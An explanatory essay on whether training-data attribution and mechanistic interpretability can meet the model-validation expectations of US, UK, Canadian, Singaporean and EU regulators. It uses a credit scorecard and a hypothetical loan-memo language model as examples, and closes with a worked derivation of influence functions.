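# Can training-data attribution meet the validation demands regulators place on high-stakes models?

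## What it means to validate a model, and what attribution offers

Validating a model means finding out whether it performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. Banks validate the models behind loan decisions, capital estimates and fraud checks. US bank supervisors issued guidance on how to do this in 2011 and rewrote it in April 2026. The practice developed around models that use a stated formula to turn a few inputs into a number, which can later be compared with what happened. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text using billions of numerical weights set automatically during training. Nobody can tell how it judges a borrower by reading the weights, and a paragraph of advice does not come with a predicted default rate that a validator could check against actual defaults.

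Banks have nonetheless begun to use AI in lending. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), a trade-press report, describes banks that use AI to score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, found that three lenders' uses of generative AI were more practical than transformational and that data problems were common among them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, puts credit decisioning first in its list of everyday uses that examiners may encounter. These sources don't establish how many banks use language models in credit decisions, but supervisors are evidently preparing for it.

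Two kinds of research tools might supply some of the missing evidence. Training-data attribution ("attribution" for short) is any method that scores training examples by their contribution to a given model behaviour. Mechanistic tools explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. Whether either would be enough for validation depends on what a validator has to show.

### The parts of validation, on a credit scorecard

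The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the current US text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers know as SR 26-2. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI. Its definitions are still the natural ones to use, because the OCC wrote its later framework for generative systems as a supplement to existing model risk practice.

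SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions that rely on a model's output. This risk can arise because the model is wrong or because people misuse it. The agencies warn that even an accurate, well-built model carries high risk if a bank applies it to the wrong job. The level of risk depends partly on the model's assumptions, complexity and input quality, and partly on its materiality, meaning how much business depends on the output and how important the purpose is. The more material the model, the more rigorous the validation should be.

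A credit scorecard is about the simplest model to which all this applies. The invented one below starts every small-business applicant at 500 points and adds more for three characteristics.

| Characteristic | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in business | under 2 | 2 to 5 | over 5 |
| Late payments in the past two years | 3 or more | 1 or 2 | none |
| Yearly cash earnings divided by yearly loan payments | under 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.5 | over 1.5 |

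At 600 points, thirty borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and each further 20 points doubles those odds. For a total of S points, then:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + 30 × 2^((S − 600) / 20))

A three-year-old firm with one late payment and a ratio of 1.2 scores 560. Its odds of repaying are 7.5 to 1, so its probability of default is about 11.8%. The bank can use that probability to calculate its expected loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) restates the standard formula for credit portfolios, in which expected loss equals the probability of default times the share of the exposure lost in a default times the amount exposed. If the firm wants to borrow $100,000 and the bank usually loses 40% of what defaulting borrowers owe, the expected loss is about $4,700, which the bank can build into the interest rate.

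**Conceptual soundness** concerns the quality of the model's design and construction. The agencies expect validators to assess and document the key modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, data selection and developers' tests. With the scorecard, a validator can go through the table cell by cell and ask, for example, why a firm's age stops mattering after five years. The validator can also ask whether the developer tested the points on loans held back from the fitting and on loans from later years. The selection of data deserves particular suspicion because the developer could learn only from loans the bank made. Firms it turned away have no repayment record, so the points may mislead for applicants who resemble them.

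The agencies also concede that examining a model's theoretical construction does not suit every model, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some. They had non-generative models in mind, but this is the most obvious place in SR 26-2 for the kind of evidence that attribution and mechanistic tools produce.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the bank made 1,000 loans to firms with 560 points. The scorecard predicts about 118 defaults, and the bank counts 180. A recession could produce this result even if the scorecard still ranks borrowers in the right order, because borrowers do not default independently. As Nagaraj and Lee explain, the usual capital models include a common economic factor that pushes many borrowers towards default at once. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation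 would be about ten, and a result six standard deviations above the prediction would almost rule out chance. The validator has to work out whether a flawed model or a bad year caused the extra defaults, for instance by checking whether firms with 600 points still default less often than firms with 560. Depending on the answer, the bank might adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one.

Outcomes take time to arrive. This is one reason for **ongoing monitoring**, which means repeatedly checking that a model in use still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Suppose the bank starts taking applications online, and the share of applicants with under two years in business rises from a tenth to a third. Even before any new borrower defaults, the bank knows that it now relies more on the part of the scorecard for which it had the least data. It can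 add an overlay (a manual correction to the output) while it gathers more.

The agencies define **effective challenge** as critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. Those experts need the knowledge to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Nagaraj and Lee follow the slightly different wording of the 2011 guidance, which lists competence, incentive and influence, and they think the exercise loses its value if any of these is missing. On the scorecard, a reviewer from outside the lending team might refit the model without the row for years in business, find that it ranks borrowers just as well, and make the developers drop the row. The review would not be an effective challenge if the reviewer could only file a memo about the finding.

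Most of this is easy because the scorecard is small enough that anyone can change one cell and recompute an applicant's score by hand. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes the 2011 guidance as a product of "a world of deterministic statistical models" and argues that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. It also warns against removing a framework without replacing it. The difficulty it points to is real and begins with how developers make a language model.

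### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

Developers start with pretraining, in which they collect web-scale text and train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The model learns grammar and accounting conventions this way, along with whatever people on the internet believe about which kinds of business fail. Hardly any of the text was included because someone judged it a sound basis for lending.

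Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can teach it a format, a tone or a specialised task. Many developers also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A behaviour learned this way may come from the scoring rule, even if no document contains an example of it.

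A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, but its output also depends on the prompt. The prompt contains the user's material, any standing instructions, and often documents that a search system has retrieved. This text can determine what the model writes even if it was never part of the training data.

In a hypothetical case, a bank takes a language model that another company pretrained and fine-tunes it on 40,000 of its own past small-business loan files. Each file contains an application, the firm's accounts and the memo in which a loan officer recommended approval or refusal. The fine-tuned model reads a new application and drafts a recommendation with reasons. A loan officer reads the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs it.

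Small-business lending is an awkward place to try this. *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending* (Spiegel, 2026) reports that banks with heavier AI use tend to have higher returns on assets, but also more problem loans and a smaller share of small-business lending. The suggested explanation is that AI helps banks process hard data such as credit scores and financial statements, whereas small-business loans rely more on soft information such as personal and business relationships. The evidence is about AI in general and shows only an association. A language model trained on officers' memos might well be able to use soft information too, but that information was not in the scorecard's three rows and would be the hardest for a validator to check.

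Suppose the applicant with 560 points is a bakery, and the model's draft recommends refusal because "seasonal revenue makes repayment uncertain". The scorecard has no row for seasonal revenue. The remark might come from web articles about failed bakeries in the pretraining data, or from the bank's fine-tuning data, which might include memos by one cautious officer who turned down seasonal firms for years. Perhaps reinforcement learning rewarded firm conclusions over hesitant ones. The remark might also come from a line about seasonal trades in the bank's credit policy, which is part of the prompt, or from an industry report, ten years out of date, that the search system fetched. The draft would read the same in every case, but the bank would need a different remedy for each. It can remove the officer's memos and fine-tune again, and it can correct a prompt or replace a report in an afternoon,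 but it can do very little about the pretraining text.

At least an officer signs the drafted recommendation before the loan is made. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish a credit model, whose output someone then uses, from an AI agent, which moves funds or edits records itself. With a credit model, there is usually time and human review between a mistaken estimate and a loss, and some decisions can be reversed. The drafted recommendation resembles the credit model in this respect, as long as officers actually read what they sign.

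### What attribution and mechanistic tools would add

Attribution aims to identify which training examples pushed the model towards the bakery draft. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as estimating the contribution of individual training examples to a model's outputs, and lists its uses to date as debugging models and selecting and valuing training data. In principle, one could measure a file's effect by removing it, training the model again and comparing the two drafts. Doing that 40,000 times would take too much computation, so most methods that scale to large models estimate the effect. They compare the direction in which each training example pushes the weights with the direction that would make the output more likely, and produce a ranked list of loan files. Influence functions are the best-known family of these methods.

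Attribution has a clear appeal for assessing conceptual soundness, because SR 26-2 counts data selection as part of a model's design. If one officer's refusals headed the attribution list, the validator would know which few dozen of the 40,000 files to read. The computation also looks manageable at this scale. Liu and colleagues built software that can collect what it needs during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and they ran several methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four high-end processors. Each of their timed runs covered 512 training sequences. Even at one sequence per file, the bank's 40,000 files would be about 78 times as many, but that is still tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

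It is uncertain how far a validator can trust the list. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own method, describes identifying the training data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples and tracing facts, and found that no method performed best on every task. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, argues that attribution's distinctive value is in explanation, and cautions that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the ones to train it on next. A validator can sensibly treat a high-ranking file as a lead to follow up, for example by fine-tuning again without the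 suspect files.

An attribution ranking can also mislead, because it always puts something first. If the remark about seasonal revenue came from the outdated industry report in the prompt, attribution over the loan files will still rank one of them first, and the report will not be on the list because it was never training data.

Mechanistic tools examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing the bakery's application. Researchers search these for features (patterns that correspond to a concept, such as seasonal trade) and circuits (the pathways that connect features to an output). They can then suppress a pattern and see whether the recommendation changes. A validator could use this test to check whether the draft relied on the retrieved report or on something the draft never mentions, such as the bakery's postcode. The test requires access to the model's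 weights but not its training data, and it would not show which training files, if any, led the model to rely on that information.

Neither kind of tool can determine whether the bakery would have repaid the loan. If the officer refuses the loan, the bank will never be able to find out from its own records either.

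## Which validation rules reach language models

SR 26-2, the main US text on validating models, does not cover a language model that drafts loan recommendations, and the framework the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 sets no expectations for banks. British and Canadian supervisors define "model" broadly enough to include such a system, and EU law will impose binding duties on some credit models from December 2027. So whether regulators demand the kind of evidence that attribution might supply depends on where the bank operates and, in the United States, on how one interprets a footnote.

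### How the US guidance came to leave language models out

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their original guidance in April 2011, and bankers called it SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, and they told banks to review every model at least once a year. The guidance stayed in place for fifteen years, and banks extended it to machine learning as they adopted the technology. The OCC encouraged this in a 2021 handbook booklet, telling examiners that controls on an AI system should match the risk of the function it supported, even if the system did not meet the definition of a model. Examiners could therefore review a bank's chatbot even though it produced text rather than quantitative estimates.

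On 17 April 2026 the agencies withdrew all of this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026; Bulletin 2026-13) rescinded the 2011 guidance and the 2021 booklet, along with a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. SR 26-2 replaced them. The OCC had already begun to relax its position in October 2025, when it told community banks that the old guidance did not require annual model validation.

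The new guidance is narrower. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or has moved beyond traditional community banking. They now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, and exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the key changes. The small-business scorecard would still count as a model because its developer used statistics on past loans to choose the points, even though a loan officer can add them up by hand.

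In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing answers) from the guidance, describing both as novel and rapidly evolving. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The OCC put the exclusion in the body of its bulletin but left out the sentence about the bank's own controls, so a banker who read only the bulletin would think the agencies were more lenient than they are.

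The agencies don't define generative AI, which leaves its boundary unclear. Suppose the bank replaces the part of its model that writes text with a small layer that outputs a single probability of default for each application. The system now produces a quantitative estimate and no text, so it is arguably a non-generative AI model, to which the agencies apply their principles. If the bank instead leaves the model intact and has it write the same probability in a sentence, the model is generative and falls outside the principles' scope. Nearly all the weights could be identical in the two versions, and a validator would have the same trouble finding out why either one gives bakeries a poor rating.

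Even where the guidance applies, it has little direct force. The agencies write that a bank will not face supervisory criticism (formal findings that examiners expect a bank to fix) for failing to follow it. In another footnote, they reserve the right to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. "Unsafe or unsound" is the general standard in US banking law for conduct that endangers a bank, whatever technology the bank uses. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for having no validation report, but would need to find, for example, that weak control of a model had led to illegal lending or exposed the bank to serious losses.

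In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. US agencies use such requests to collect public comment before deciding whether to write anything new. News coverage up to November 2026 gives no sign that the request had appeared, though that doesn't prove it hadn't. A delay would not be surprising, because Stanley (2026) reports in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that by June regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

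### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners, as Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

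The OCC says that the principles in the April guidance apply to non-generative, non-agentic models, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic ones. The framework has sixteen components in six groups, with two components appearing twice.

| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
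| Control | Human review or monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

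The component on model risk management restores some of what the April footnote removed. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. The scope, frequency and independence of this work may vary with the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, how far it depends on outside suppliers, and its non-determinism, meaning that the same prompt can produce different answers. A validator who had worked under SR 11-7 would recognise most of this, but the OCC presents all of it as optional, usually using "may" and "could".

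When a bank rates the risk of a use, it could weigh explainability along with the consequences of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much autonomy the system has. Under this approach, an opaque model can still be acceptable, but its opacity presumably raises the rating, and a higher rating calls for tighter controls. On compliance, the OCC also acknowledges that complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that the bank has broken a rule.

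The same list of risk factors includes provenance. In attribution research, the word usually refers to the document that contains or supports the information in an output. The OCC more likely means where the system and its components came from, because it lists provenance alongside the owner and the degree of autonomy as details that a bank's inventory of AI systems may record.

Lineage, which the OCC mentions under data governance, is the record of where data came from and what happened to it along the way. For the 40,000 loan files in the fine-tuning example, lineage would show which database they came from, which files the bank discarded and who removed the customers' names. Data governance may also cover the quality and representativeness of the data, as well as data the system produces, such as logged prompts and outputs. A bank can assemble nearly all of this without looking inside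 the model, but it would still not know which files led to the remark about the bakery's seasonal revenue.

The OCC again ties the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing to how material the use is. It groups testing with internal audit and independent challenge, all of which are meant to provide evidence that controls still work. It also says that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation" and more direct human oversight.

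The OCC wants examiners to judge a system by what could go wrong, regardless of how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The bank's loan-memo system falls between the two. An officer signs the memos it drafts, which should lower its risk rating. But the memos concern whether a business gets credit, and a bakery that is refused may close before it can apply again. An examiner could reasonably place the system in a high or middle tier, depending largely on how often officers change the drafts.

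None of this creates a formal obligation. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves, but it still expects everything a bank does to be safe, sound and lawful. Schroeder (2026), in the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, although it lacks the legal force of a rule. This is plausible, because a bank that knows what guidance its examiner is using will prepare for the examiner's questions.

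### The state examiners' playbook

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, had released an AI resource for state examiners seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The resource is for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. It contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) confirms that it covers generative AI.

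Pape notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number. Their share of bank assets is much smaller, because the very largest US banks hold national charters and answer to the OCC. Every state-chartered bank with federal deposit insurance also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A state examiner with a list of questions about generative AI and a federal examiner whose model guidance excludes generative AI could therefore review the same loan-memo system. By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described AI oversight as part of routine state supervision, with expectations for how banks document their use of AI.

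### Does the exclusion relieve US banks of anything?

The agencies may have meant the April footnote to give banks more leeway. The OCC announced the revision as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" on the institutions it supervises. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI in a speech reported in *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). The rescissions also support this reading. The 2021 booklet had explicitly extended risk management to AI systems that were not models, and the agencies could have kept that sentence if they wanted examiners to keep applying it in the same form.

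The opposite reading is that banks have the same duties as before and only lack instructions. Stanley argues that banks must still address the risks of generative AI without guidance. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, makes the related argument that examiners already have tools to ensure these systems operate safely. SR 26-2 gives this reading some support, since the agencies tell banks to choose appropriate controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

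Supervisors' conduct also supports this. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. Schroeder adds that they have asked which advanced models banks use, what limits banks place on them and how banks monitor them. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain growing AI risks. These reports concern AI generally, including cybersecurity and financial stability, so they are weak evidence about what an examiner would ask of a lending model.

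The second reading seems right that the duty remains, and the first seems right about the form it takes. A bank must still control the risk of a language model that influences its lending, because the law on unsafe practices and the laws on fair lending make no exception for generative AI. But there is no longer a shared description of adequate evidence. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could ask for the assessment of conceptual soundness and expect a document with roughly that title. Now a bank could answer with an attribution study, or with test results, human review and a cap on loan size, and no federal text ranks any of these above the others.

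Bowman's remarks don't fully support the first reading, because she was speaking of low-risk uses, and small-business lending would be hard to describe that way. Under the second reading, the duty is difficult to enforce because the evidence it requires is undefined. Enforcement may be getting harder, because recent policies raise the threshold for supervisory criticism. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If the policies stay, an examiner who doubts a bank's evidence about a language model will need a stronger case before making a formal finding.

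Congress might still change the rules. Federal agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Courts are a more immediate concern for some banks. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The figure covers all industries and probably starts from a small number, but a bank that keeps sparse validation records because its examiner accepts them may have to show them to a plaintiff's lawyer.

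### Britain, Canada and Singapore

In Britain, the relevant text is supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model begins much like the American one but allows the output to be qualitative, so it covers a system that writes loan memos. The statement has no exclusion for generative AI.

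The PRA's five principles cover model identification and risk rating, governance, development and use, independent validation, and risk mitigation. Under the development principle, a bank should be able to show that its data suit the intended use, represent the relevant population and contain no inappropriate bias. Banks consider interpretability and explainability when rating a model's complexity, so a language model would start with a high rating and face more validation. A supervisory statement sets expectations rather than rules, but this one has more weight than SR 26-2 because the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and British law can hold senior managers personally accountable.

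Canada's guidance names AI more explicitly. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal supervisor, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks, insurers and trust companies of any size. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, and requires only that the model process input data to generate results. Under the guideline, institutions should be able to trace their development data and document where it came from. OSFI expects them to scrutinize riskier models more closely, and it counts a model's complexity and autonomy towards its risk.

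A Canadian bank that fine-tunes a purchased model could meet the data expectation quite well for its own loan files but hardly at all for the pretraining text. How much OSFI will accept in place of the missing records is still unclear. Supervisors tend to settle such questions in examinations, and none have yet taken place under the new guideline.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The proposal covers all financial institutions and includes generative AI and AI agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. It would then apply controls in proportion to that rating, including controls on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight and testing. MAS proposed a twelve-month transition period after the final text is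 issued. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but how well an institution observes it can affect MAS's overall view of that institution's risk.

### The EU's duties for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only regime here that is legislation. It classifies any AI system intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings, as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. If the bakery is a limited company, a system that assesses only the company would not be in this category. If the baker trades under her own name, or the system also assesses her as guarantor of the loan, the bank would have to assume that the Act applies.

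The Act exempts some systems that perform preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, and it seems hard to draft a credit assessment of a person without doing that. A bank would therefore probably struggle to claim the exemption, even if it argued that its system only drafts recommendations in preparation for a human assessment.

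Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for credit assessment and runs it as its own system would normally become the provider and have to meet several requirements that overlap with validation.

Data governance is the closest of these requirements to attribution. The provider must examine the training, validation and test data for possible biases and gaps, and record how it collected the data and where they came from. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider's technical documentation must describe the data sets, including their provenance and how they were selected, and explain how the provider used or modified any third party's pre-trained system. This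 last requirement suggests that the legislators foresaw fine-tuning, but it is less clear how far a bank must account for a pretraining corpus that it did not choose and may never see.

The provider must also make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. People overseeing the system must be able to override it, and its design must account for the risk that they will trust it too readily. Its accuracy must be appropriate to its purpose, and the instructions for use must state the measures of accuracy. A loan officer who receives the draft about seasonal revenue should therefore be able to tell what the remark is based on well enough to decide whether to accept it. The Act does not prescribe a technique for this. A list of the lines in the application and the policy that the draft relied on might help the officer more than a ranking of old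 loan files.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year to 2 December 2027. Regulators cannot enforce them against European banks before then. From that date, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How well the rules fit opaque models

The table sets the regimes side by side.

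| Regime | Covers language models? | Binding? | On training data | On explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Not if generative or agentic | No | Assess data selection | Interpretability measures are one option |
| US: OCC framework | Yes | No; for examiners | Quality, lineage, representativeness | A possible factor in rating risk |
| UK: PRA SS1/23 | Yes, through a wide definition | Supervisory expectation | Suitable, representative, no inappropriate bias | A factor in rating complexity |
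| Canada: OSFI E-23 | Yes, AI included by name | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 | Suitable, with a documented origin | More scrutiny at higher risk |
| Singapore: MAS proposal of 2025 | Yes, including agents | Guideline, not law | Controls in proportion to risk | Controls in proportion to risk |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, for assessing a person's credit | Law, from 2 December 2027 | Relevant, representative, origin documented | Users must be able to interpret outputs |

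Nothing in the column on training data requires evidence of counterfactual influence, which is how an output would change if an example were removed and the model retrained. The regimes cover whether the data set as a whole is suitable and whether the bank knows where it came from. A bank could satisfy them with good records and a statistical comparison between its loan files and its current applicants. Attribution could still help by exposing a small group of files with an outsized effect, which a description of the whole data set would miss. But using it would be the bank's choice, and the bank would have to persuade its supervisor that the method works.

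Supervisors have started to discuss how much explanation they can reasonably expect. In *Managing Explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and colleagues (2025) find that supervisors' rules on model risk seldom mention explainability explicitly. The requirements for documentation, validation and independent review imply it, because they presuppose that somebody at the bank understands why the model produces its results. Such understanding is hard to achieve with deep learning and harder still with language models.

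They propose adjusting the rules. Supervisors could accept a model that is difficult to explain if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank has assessed its risks and added safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest stricter treatment, such as limiting complex AI to certain kinds of exposure or setting a minimum for the capital figure it can produce. This trade-off is attractive for fraud detection, where a bank soon learns which alerts were right, but harder to make for the loan-memo system, whose results arrive late or, for refused applicants, not at all.

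The paper is also cautious about the explanation techniques banks already use, most of which score how much each input contributed to an output. These scores can be inaccurate, and they can be unstable, giving two nearly identical applicants different explanations. Supervisors who distrust these scores will also ask whether a ranking of training files is accurate and stable.

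## How training-data attribution works

Researchers use "attribution" for three different questions, and whether a ranking of training files is accurate depends on which one it is meant to answer. The first is which training examples made a difference to the output (counterfactual influence). The second is which document supports the statement, whether or not the model learned anything from it (provenance). The third, and the easiest to answer, is which text matches the output word for word.

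### One statement, three sources

Even for a simple fact, the passage ranked as most influential may not contain that fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text, and searched all 365 million passages in C4 for those that most influenced particular factual statements. For "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney", the passage their method ranked highest was about Gerlaw City, which is named after a Robert Gerlaw. The passage does not mention Disneyland, but it states twice that a place was named after a person, and that pattern may well make "Walt Disney" a more likely completion.

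Suppose the same collection contains a biography that says Disney named the park after himself, and a quiz that asks whether "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" is true or false. The biography is the right answer to the provenance question, even if the model would have completed the sentence just as confidently without it. The quiz is the closest word-for-word match, but it doesn't support the statement, because it would contain the same words if the statement were false.

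The gap between influence and support goes beyond odd cases. Across several thousand facts, Chang and colleagues found that a standard keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their own method found passages that did more to raise the model's probability of stating it. They reserve the word "attribution" for finding the supporting passages. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a widely used attribution method, instead defines fact tracing as identifying the examples that cause a model to generate a fact. A validator who receives an "attribution score" from a supplier should therefore ask whether it measures support or influence.

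Word-for-word matching needs by far the least computation of the three. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the complete training data of an open model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the system can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of a response that occur in the data, keeps those made of many or unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and sorts the documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

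The developers warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or evidence for it. For the bakery draft, the phrase "makes repayment uncertain" might match a memo in which the officer went on to approve the loan. The method also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the match into short fragments that many files share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

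Matching may also be weakest for the model's decision, the part a bank cares about most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matched text lay in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is often a single word, which leaves little to match, and a recommendation to refuse a loan would have the same problem.

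### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates counterfactual influence from the finished model, without retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use in deep learning to Koh and Liang (2017).

Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ) over n examples as small as possible. For a language model, the loss on a text is lower when the model gives that text a higher probability. Suppose training has reached the minimum, and give one example z a small amount of extra weight, ε. The weights now have to minimise

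L(θ) + ε × loss(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε × g_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, meaning its slope with respect to every weight. The weights must move until the slope of L cancels this addition. How fast the slope of L changes as the weights move is its curvature, which for many weights is a table called the Hessian, H. Setting the sum of the two effects to zero gives

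H × (change in θ per unit of ε) + g_z = 0

so the weights move by −H⁻¹g_z per unit of ε. Dividing by the curvature makes sense because the same push moves the weights further across a shallow valley than up a steep slope. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ g_z

The remaining step is to find how much this matters for the query, the output that the validator wants to explain. Multiplying the change in weights by the gradient of the query's loss, g_q, gives

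change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

A positive result means that removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported it. Most methods drop the 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking. Koh and Liang measured the effect of adding weight to an example, so their formula has the opposite sign, and a validator who confuses the two conventions would rank the examples in reverse order.

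### A model with one weight

The formula is easy to check on a model whose single weight is its prediction for every input. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each is half the squared error. The weight that minimises the average loss is the mean, 4, and the curvature of that loss is 1.

Removing the 10 lowers the mean, and therefore the weight, from 4 to 2, a change of −2. The formula predicts a change of −1.5, because the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the inverse curvature is 1, and their product is divided by the four examples. For a query value of 5, the loss is 0.5 when the weight is 4 and 4.5 when the weight is 2, so removing the 10 raises the loss by 4.0. The gradient of the query loss is 4 − 5 = −1, so the formula predicts a rise of −1 × −1.5 = 1.5.

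The estimate is too low for two reasons. First, the formula keeps the curvature fixed, although removing the 10 reduces it by a quarter. With three examples left, the push of 6 moves the weight by 6/3 rather than 6/4. Second, the formula treats the query loss as a straight line with the slope it has at 4, but the loss steepens as the weight moves away from 5. With the correct shift of −2, the straight line would give a rise of 2.0, but the actual rise is 4.0.

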